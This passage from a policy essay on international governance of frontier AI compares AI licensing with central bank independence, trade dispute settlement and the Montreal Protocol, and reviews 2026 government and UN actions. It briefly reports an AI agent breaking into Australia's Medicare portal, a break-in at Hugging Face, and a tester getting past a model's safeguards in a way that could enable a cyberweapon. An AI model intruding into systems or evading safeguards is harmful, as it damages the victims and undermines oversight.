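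USTR objected that the Appellate Body had turned a ban on discrimination into a test of whether a regulation has a "detrimental impact" on imports. If the United States challenged the heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act, which apply mostly to American companies, it might win more easily under the test it rejects. If the EU lost, it could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, although the EU has spent years condemning that practice. The interim arrangement would provide a final ruling in a dispute between the EU and China.

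In the second dispute, one country's institute has tested a model and found it safe, but another country refuses the result and demands its own test. WTO rules require governments to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as good as their own, which leaves a panel little to enforce. A mutual recognition agreement, in which governments list the laboratories and methods they will accept, would be a better basis. Such agreements usually send disputes to a joint committee, and the members could add a panel of technical experts for cases the committee cannot settle. Posner and Yoo's dependent arbitrators would suit this role, since both sides would want experts they trusted and the question would be narrow. The same disputes would come up regularly under any scheme that certified national regulators.

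The third possibility is that an AI agent run by a company in one country causes damage in another, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The ICJ is the obvious forum for a claim between governments, but it needs the consent of both. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1986, and China has not accepted it. States avoid the ICJ even when they agree in principle. Hathaway notes that many states that ratified the Genocide Convention opted out of the clause that sends disputes to the court.

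Australia's legal case would also be difficult. A state must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm from its territory, so Australia would have to show that the American government had been careless, not only OpenAI. Suing the company in a national court would be easier.

Governments have used arbitration to settle disputes over cross-border harm. In the 1930s, Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate after fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State. Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. Both countries had factories near the border, so each could imagine being on either side of a future dispute. Few countries could expect to be on both sides of disputes over AI agents, because few host the companies that build the most capable ones.

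| Condition | Safety rule alleged to be protectionist | Refusal to accept a test result | Harm from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal stakes | Yes, between countries that sell AI to each other | Only if both have capable testing institutes | Weak, since most countries would only be victims |
| Precise rules | Partly: trade law exists but nobody has applied it to frontier models | Yes, if the governments have agreed on a method | No: "reasonable care" has no settled meaning for AI |
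| Repeated dealings | Yes, through trade | Yes, with each new model | Uncertain, since serious incidents may be rare |
| Bounded remedy | Yes: tariffs in proportion to lost trade | Yes: a repeat test or acceptance of the result | No, unless the states agree on a maximum in advance |

### What the Council of Europe convention provides

The governments that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention created neither a court nor a shared regulator. The convention requires its parties to make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party can either apply the same obligations to private companies or choose other measures to address the risks. National security is largely outside the convention's scope.

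If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. The conference to which the parties report can help them reach a friendly settlement and can recommend an interpretation, but it cannot issue a binding judgment. Each party must also provide domestic remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems.

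People in the Council of Europe's 46 member states can still take a complaint about AI to the European Court of Human Rights after trying their national courts. That court would apply the older human rights convention, though, and it has no jurisdiction over the United States or Canada. Having no court of its own probably made the AI convention easier for such countries to sign. Judges would also have found the AI convention difficult to apply, because it consists mostly of broad principles that each party can carry out in its own way.

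### Which disputes could go to a court?

A court can offer two governments an impartial reading of their agreement, which neither can produce alone. The governments can check the court's work fairly well because judges publish their reasons, though people who read the same reasons may disagree. The United States, for example, objected to WTO rulings that most other members were willing to accept.

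How much confidential information a state would have to reveal depends on the evidence the case requires. A panel could judge an alleged trade barrier mostly from published rules and sales figures. In a case about an AI agent's behaviour, the judges might need the developer's internal logs, and the host government could refuse to hand them over. Closed hearings would help protect confidential evidence, and a treaty could allow the judges to draw inferences from a refusal.

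Governments have to want the rule that the court applies, even if they disagree about AI in general. That makes disputes about trade and test results the best candidates. The United States and China are much less likely to let judges decide whether either has exceeded a limit on training, because the stakes would be high, the rules new and the remedy hard to limit. For those disputes, it seems more realistic to have a commission of experts from both countries that meets in private, like the one the Soviet Union and the United States set up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms agreements.

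The United States has shown that a member can disable an organisation's court without leaving, by blocking the appointment of judges. An AI treaty could prevent this by letting a named outsider choose a judge when a member blocks an appointment, as many arbitration agreements already do when a party refuses to choose an arbitrator. Or it could keep sitting judges in office until their successors arrive. A government that wanted to escape the tribunal would then have to withdraw openly.

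## Would states let an independent authority license or halt AI models?

A court can rule only after one state has accused another of breaking their agreement, and by then the disputed model may have been in use for months. A licensing authority could block the model before its release or halt its use immediately. Governments that host AI developers would give up more control by pooling this power than by pooling any other. Yet governments have given independent central banks a comparable power over money, for a reason that seems at first to apply to AI too.

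### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to believe

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott give the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But if people build there anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy, and they can work this out before they start. The government has this time inconsistency problem even if it is honest and well informed.

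Monetary policy has the same problem. Employers and unions agree on wages in advance, based on how fast they expect prices to rise. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output grows for a while. A government that has promised stable prices is therefore tempted to break its promise once wages are fixed.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out what happens when everyone sees this coming. In a common version of their model, the government chooses inflation to minimise this loss:

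½π² + ½λ(*a*(π − πᵉ) − *k*)²

Here π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages. Each point of surprise inflation adds *a* points to output. The government would like output to be *k* points above its normal level, and λ is the weight it puts on output compared with inflation. For any given πᵉ, its best choice satisfies

π = λ*a*(*k* − *a*(π − πᵉ)).

People can predict that choice, so they expect the inflation they get. The surprise is then zero, which leaves π = λ*ak*. With *a* = 1, λ = 0.5 and *k* = 2, inflation is 1 point and output is no higher than normal.

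| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps a promise of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| It breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Nobody believes it | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| A banker with λ = 0.1 decides | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.02 |

The government would be better off being believed and keeping its promise than not being believed. But if people believed the promise, the government would gain by breaking it, so they don't believe it.

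Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. A banker with λ = 0.1 cuts inflation to 0.2 points but does less to soften a recession. If a shock would reduce output by 3 points, the government would use extra inflation to offset 1 point of the loss, while the banker would offset only about 0.3. With these numbers, the government is still better off with the banker unless shocks are very large (a standard deviation above about 3.3 points of output).

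### Does independence really lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7 and 9 percent in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence made no visible difference to growth.

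The correlation does not prove that independence caused the low inflation. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen, 1995) argues that countries with a strong financial industry opposed to inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent bank to protect it. Laws can also be a poor guide to practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the bank's governor was replaced mattered more. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) reviewed 59 studies and found that journals had favoured positive results, but a real effect remained after correcting for this. Independence therefore probably helps mainly where powerful groups want low inflation and governments respect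 their own laws.

### Why European governments shared a central bank

By the late 1980s, most members of the European Monetary System, which kept exchange rates between their currencies stable, had little control over their own monetary policy left to give up. To hold their exchange rates, they had to follow the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, which set interest rates to suit German conditions. A shared central bank gave France and Italy a vote on European monetary policy, which they had lacked while following the Bundesbank. Germany was giving up real power, and it insisted that the new bank be at least as independent as the Bundesbank. Historians still argue about how much reunification influenced Germany's decision to agree.

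The European Central Bank (ECB) took over monetary policy for the euro area in 1999. Its founding treaty forbids it to take instructions from any government, and no country has a veto over interest rates. Members of its Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, so they cannot seek reappointment. Every EU member would have to ratify a new treaty to change these rules.

The ECB's later power over banking licences is a closer precedent for AI than its power over interest rates. Before the financial crisis, national supervisors had often been lenient with their own banks. When some of those banks needed rescuing, countries with sounder banks did not want to pay for the rescues without a say in supervising the banks. In June 2012, euro area leaders made a common supervisor a condition for letting their rescue fund put money directly into troubled banks. Since November 2014 the ECB has granted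 and withdrawn banking licences throughout the euro area. In 2018 it withdrew the licence of ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, which the US Treasury had accused of money laundering.

States have pooled the power to license and close important companies. But they did so after a ruinous crisis and in return for access to shared money, and they gave the power to an institution that already existed. An AI authority would start without any of these conditions.

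### How secure is the Federal Reserve?

An ordinary law gives the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, its independence. President Trump, who wants lower interest rates, tried in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over alleged false statements in mortgage applications. She denies wrongdoing. No president had tried to remove a governor since Congress created the bank in 1913. The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of the chairman, Jerome Powell, which it ended in April 2026.

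The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 on 29 June 2026 that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, whom President Trump had tried to fire, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that governors serve staggered 14-year terms and that a president needs cause to remove them (Reuters, *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). But on the same day the court let presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that this overturned a 91-year-old precedent, and that Roberts left Trump free to try to fire Cook again if he gave her notice and a chance to respond.

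The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September under Kevin Warsh, the chairman Trump had chosen, and in October Trump tried again, setting up a committee to investigate Cook (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). She has refused to appear before it in December, calling the process unfair (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

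The bank has therefore kept making decisions the president dislikes, though its legal protection survived by a single vote. The ruling on other agencies probably matters more for AI, because if Congress set up an ordinary agency to license frontier models, the president could dismiss its leaders over any decision he disliked. Foreign governments would then have little reason to treat the agency's decisions as independent.

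A treaty can protect officials better. In February 2018 Latvia barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the head of its central bank and a member of the ECB's Governing Council, from his post over bribery allegations. A year later the EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban because Latvia had not shown it enough evidence. A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023, so protection this strong can also benefit officials who are later found guilty.

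### Caution becomes expensive when the model is ready

A promise to hold back dangerous AI models, like a promise of low inflation, is easy to make in advance but harder to keep later. By the time a model is finished, the developer has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and the evidence of danger is usually unclear enough to argue about.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to pause development and deployment if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Its example of an ambiguous threshold was biology, where its models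 passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

Competition also mattered. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". It replaces the pause with public goals, on which the company grades itself, and risk reports every three to six months, which outsiders review in some circumstances.

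Anthropic changed its policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it did not break a promise just before a release. Its reasons are also respectable. But anyone who doubted in 2023 that a company would stop while its rivals carried on would have seen that doubt confirmed, and will presumably trust the next such promise less.

### The calls to pace the frontier

Within months, leading developers were asking for outside help to slow down. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, according to The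 Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as preparation in case one ever became necessary.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, writing in an essay that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models (reprinted in Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chairman of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

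The motives of the AI companies calling for a slowdown are open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise regard their appeal as a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. The challenge is clever but not quite fair, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, just as someone can vote for higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra.

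### Where the comparison with central banks fails

Voters and governments can see whether a central bank is meeting its target because the statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the danger of AI models, and Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that even developers could not produce one. An authority told to keep AI "safe" would have to decide for itself what that meant, so governments would be handing over the choice of a goal as well as the means of reaching it.

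Mistakes are also easier to correct in monetary policy than in releasing AI models. A central bank that sets interest rates too low can raise them a few weeks later, though this does some damage in the meantime. Suppose that releasing an AI model is worth 10 and there is a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous. Further tests would reduce that value by 2 but reveal any danger before release, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model quickly and limit the harm to 20, immediate release would be worth 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9, which is better than waiting. If nobody could recall the model and the harm would be 400, immediate release would be worth 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10. A licence before release is therefore most valuable for open models, which people can copy and keep permanently, and for models that might do severe damage in their first days.

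The biggest difference is that with AI, the temptation to break a promise comes largely from rivals. The government in Barro and Gordon's model has no competitor. It breaks its promises because of its own voters, so it gains from binding itself whatever its neighbours do. But if a country binds only its own AI developers, it may lose its lead while the dangerous model appears somewhere else. Amodei accepts this limit in the passage Berkowitz quotes, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American companies were six months ahead, they could delay by four months and still lead, but an eight-month delay would put them behind.

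Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem between companies. The break-in at Hugging Face shook Sam Altman enough that OpenAI paused its own model training. One company can evidently pause briefly after an accident, but a long pause while rivals catch up is much harder.

For these reasons, one country could not solve the problem by appointing a cautious AI regulator modeled on Rogoff's central banker. Rogoff's banker also does worst when shocks are large, and AI governance may well face large shocks. An authority that refused almost every release would be a poor choice if a country suddenly needed a new model to repair its networks after a cyberattack.

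### A conditional rule needs less trust

A mutual, conditional rule, under which each state promises to restrain its developers for as long as the others verifiably do the same, fits the problem better. For example, the United States and China might agree that no company would release a model trained with more than a set amount of compute until 60 days after training ended. During that time, each government would run agreed tests on its own companies' models. If inspectors could not confirm that one side was complying, the other would be free to stop.

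States that set up a discretionary authority let it judge each model and refuse a licence for reasons the treaty never mentioned. Under the rule, an international body would at most establish facts, such as when a training run ended, and the treaty would already state what followed. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules, while Rogoff proposed his banker because it is hard to write a rule that can cope with every shock.

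The rule's success depends heavily on how soon cheating comes to light. Suppose two countries each get 3 points a month while both comply and 2 while both race. A country that races secretly while the other complies gets *T* points a month until the other finds out, after which both race for good. If each values every month at 90 percent of the one before, it will not gain by cheating as long as

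0.9*ᵈ* ≥ (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 2),

where *d* is the number of months before discovery. With *T* = 4, the agreement survives if discovery takes up to six months. If a secret lead is worth 10 points a month, discovery has to come within one month. An agreement that could easily hold today might therefore fail once governments believed that a few months' lead would be decisive. It would also depend on tools for verifying a halt that engineers have not yet finished.

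A rule also needs a trigger that both sides interpret in the same way. Compute and dates are crude triggers, but they are easier to verify than dangerous abilities. A rule based on compute would catch some harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained with little compute, and negotiators would have to keep revising it. A discretionary authority could adapt much faster, but rivals would fear that flexibility because each would worry about who would influence the authority's decisions.

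### How Washington halted two models

In 2026 the US government has shown that it wants the power to halt models and can use it alone. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement for early government access to frontier models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the order set a 30-day window and ruled out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. The department had probably used a kind of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had sent such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had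 used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because it is not clear that using a model over the Internet counts as exporting it.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. No neutral body could settle the dispute, and no published standard defined how much danger was too much.

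The government relented in stages, first letting Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected users on 26 June. Tech Policy Press quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later.

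Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the government's request. The administration approved a wider launch in July. In August it reportedly finished its framework for frontier models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This progressive think tank strongly opposes Trump, and its warning that he might favour friendly companies is speculation. But it is hard to dispute its main point that, after what happened to Anthropic, no American developer can treat a government request as optional.

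Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published days before the Commerce Department's letter, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei wanted outside assessment and protection against political favouritism, and that Anthropic got neither.

Other governments also keep the power to approve AI products. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register most public chatbots before offering them. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but it can't stop an American company from training or using the model in the United States.

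June's events gave countries without frontier developers a reason to want a say in halting AI models. An industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. But countries without frontier developers have little to bargain with. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their host governments can slow or stop AI.

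States have created an international licensing authority for at least one industry, seabed mining. The International Seabed Authority, founded in 1994, issues permits to explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. States could agree to this partly because none of them owned that seabed. But the United States never joined, and in April 2025 Trump told officials to speed up permits under American law instead. An AI authority, by contrast, would have to take over a power that the United States and China already exercise on their own territory.

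### Which powers over release could states share?

The United States and China can each already halt a model at home, so all they would gain from sharing this power is the other's restraint. A conditional rule would give them that directly, and a discretionary authority would add little except a neutral opinion on whether a particular model was dangerous. Smaller countries would gain much more from an authority, because they now have no vote on models that their hospitals and banks may depend on.

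Members could check, within the limits of inspection, whether everyone had kept a rule about dates and compute, but they would find it very hard to judge whether a licensing authority was making good decisions. Nobody would learn whether a model that was refused a licence would have done harm, and members might learn that a licence had been wrongly granted through a disaster. The authority would also need deep access to unreleased models, including ones with military uses. A rule that left testing to each host government would expose much less about those models.

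Neither design can work unless the main powers agree on when to hold back, and so far they don't. Company leaders have called for a slower pace, but they don't speak for the American or Chinese government. When European governments agreed to share a central bank, they had already followed a single central bank's lead for years and broadly agreed that inflation was bad. The American government has not yet published even its own standard for when a model is too dangerous to release.

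Withdrawal would also do more damage here than in most agreements, because a state that left during a halt could get a head start on the others. A treaty could require a notice period at least as long as a large training run, so that the other states had time to react. But no authority could physically prevent a government from letting its own companies carry on.

On this evidence, the major AI powers would almost certainly refuse to let an independent body license or halt their models at its own discretion. They might accept a short waiting period before release, with published criteria and an expiry date. Each government would enforce the wait on its own companies, and an international body would only confirm the dates. If they refused that too, they could promise to tell each other when they halted a model for safety reasons. A government that learned of a rival's halt in time could check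 whether its own developers were about to release something similar.

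## Could pooling work without the United States and China?

The United States and China can each stop a model on their own territory, and neither has offered to share that power. Other governments can wait for that to change or pool the powers they already have. How much they could achieve by pooling depends on whose consent each function needs.

| Function | Whose consent is essential | What a coalition could do without it |
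|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Nobody's, since most of the research is public | Publish a full assessment |
| Testing models | The developer's and its host government's, for closed models | Test any open model |
| Incident warning | Whoever ran the system, to explain what went wrong | Share what victims in member countries have seen |
| Setting and enforcing standards | The governments of the markets where the rules apply | Regulate AI sold in its own markets |
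| Inspection | The state where the data centre stands | Inspect sites on members' territory |
| Adjudication | Both sides in the dispute | Settle disputes between members |
| Licensing or halting | The host state, to stop a model's training | Refuse to let a model onto its own markets |

The UN's scientific panel has published two documents even though the United States voted against appointing its members, so the first function can work over American objections. For most of the other functions, a coalition would have authority only within its members' borders.

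States that host developers, data centres or chip factories have leverage because others need what they host. The United States has the most because it has leading AI companies and Nvidia, which designs many of the chips. But Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Hosting a data centre gives a state less leverage if it depends on another state for the equipment. The United Arab Emirates is building a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies, but it needs American export licences for the chips.

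### Why a state may refuse a deal that benefits it

Some governments would turn down a deal that made them better off if it helped a rival more. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. In 1988 Joseph Grieco put it in a formula, in which a state values a deal at

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose shared safety testing would be worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, because China would learn more from American methods than the United States would from Chinese ones. The United States would agree if its *k* were below 2. If China stood to gain 12, the United States would agree only if its *k* were below 0.5.

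A government probably has a high *k* when it thinks its rival could turn a lead into military power. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "we're leading now over China by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) criticize this attitude from the other side in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. They blame export controls on a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves less room for cooperation.

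Countries outside the race between the United States and China have less reason to worry that a partner will gain more than they do. Norway loses nothing if Kenya learns more from a joint test than Norway does. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains also matter less when many states are involved, because a state that does slightly worse than one partner still gets ahead of the states that stayed out. A coalition of smaller states should therefore be easier to form than a deal between the two leaders, unless the leaders' deal benefits both about equally, as their incident channel does.

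### What governments told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, France held a ministerial meeting on frontier AI as president of the UN Security Council. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. In the General Assembly's annual debate that year, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

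Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the UN Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

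This position predates the summer's incidents. Kratsios had rejected "centralized control and global governance" at the Council a year earlier, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February (AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

The American government has an alternative to pooling. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the government wants other countries to adopt American technology, so that American standards become the world's without a treaty. It also leads Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), a senior American official at a Pax Silica summit in June presented a declaration that treats AI mainly as an opportunity, and urged governments not to approach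 it primarily through restriction.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and developing countries to have a bigger say. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, a criticism presumably aimed at the United States. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

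Fu called for governments to coordinate their rules and standards and to improve emergency cooperation, but in Xinhua's account he did not offer to let outsiders into Chinese laboratories or to give any outside body authority over Chinese developers. A framework that needs "broad consensus" would also give China many chances to block measures it disliked. China took much the same position in 2025, when its vice foreign minister urged the Security Council to seek consensus on global AI governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025)).

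Russia's delegate said more bluntly that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should work by consensus. Of the five permanent members, France came closest to supporting pooled authority, calling for common rules and a global governance mechanism under the UN. Since the United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding resolution, the Council is unlikely to create such a mechanism.

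According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Council he wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei's idea fits the theory of relative gains well, because neither rival would gain much advantage from such a ban.

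### China's new organisation

China has gone further than the United States in one respect, by founding an international organisation for AI. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026; Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The founding members include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

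WAICO's powers are much less clear. Xinhua's reports on its founding do not describe any organs, voting rules or authority over states or companies. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored 15 AI institutions and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Each could earn one point for a charter, one for a secretariat, and one each for a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one out of five, while the EU's AI Act scored five.

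Guey and colleagues also compared who may join each body and what it is for. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the G7's AI code, for example, are tied to shared values such as democracy and human rights. WAICO's proposed design was open to any sovereign state and put development first. To measure the difference, they added up each body's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's AI bodies 0 and the AI Act −2.

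WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative scored highest (+1.5) among the bodies and agreements open to every state, ahead of the recommendation on AI ethics (+1) by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The scoring method may partly explain this, since openness counts towards the score and WAICO's values were taken from its founding statements instead of its conduct. Still, the comparison helps explain why a government that might fail a test of democratic values would find WAICO attractive.

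If WAICO followed the pattern Hooghe and Marks found, its members would want to keep their vetoes because its remit is broad. It may mostly be a place for training, aid and discussion, which could be useful to poorer countries but wouldn't give it any power over a frontier model. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). WAICO offers more countries a chance to take part, but it isn't yet clear what they will decide there.

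### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

A different group of governments published a more ambitious request two days before the Council meeting. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, although Britain's prime minister wanted to broker his own global agreement through the G20, a group of large economies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

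The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

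The proposed institution would combine regulatory and monitoring authority, but the proposal is cautiously worded. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or only publishing a method for governments to apply themselves. An institution that convenes states after a model crosses a threshold may not have the power to order anyone to stop. The signatories also address their request to the whole UN, where they would need support from many governments that have made no commitments.

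| Text | What its backers support | Power it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| American statement to the Council | Dialogue that stops short of global governance | None |
| Chinese statement to the Council | A framework centred on the UN, with broad consensus | None |
| WAICO's founding agreement | Cooperation on beneficial, safe and fair AI | None that Xinhua's reports describe |
| Call for Control | Exploring a body for standards and verification | None |

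WAICO exists but has no obvious power over AI developers. The Call describes useful powers, but its signatories have not created a body to hold them. Supporting the Call also demanded fairly little of the signatories, because few if any of them host a frontier AI company and most of the developers under verification would be based in other countries.

### A club that grew to include everyone

A universal body is open to every state, whereas a club limits its membership or reserves its benefits for states that accept its rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 started as a club and became universal. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it to reduce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in fridges and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption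 of these chemicals, so the first members did not risk acting almost alone.

Members then cut off CFC trade with countries outside the treaty in stages, so a country that stayed out lost both suppliers and customers. Members banned CFC imports from these countries from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. They also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as fridges and car air conditioners.

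China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, and India and South Korea joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member belonged. The trade restrictions on non-members encouraged countries to join, but so did a fund that the members had set up in 1990, as China and India had demanded, to help developing countries pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. A government that wanted to protect its industry could justify joining on either ground.

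The comparison is weak for AI because the largest producers of CFCs, the United States and the European Community, were in the club from the beginning. DuPont, the biggest manufacturer, was American. An AI club without the United States and China would have to put pressure on the main producers from outside.

The treaty's members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs during manufacture. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on goods designed with unapproved AI models would run into the same difficulty.

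### A court that most great powers never joined

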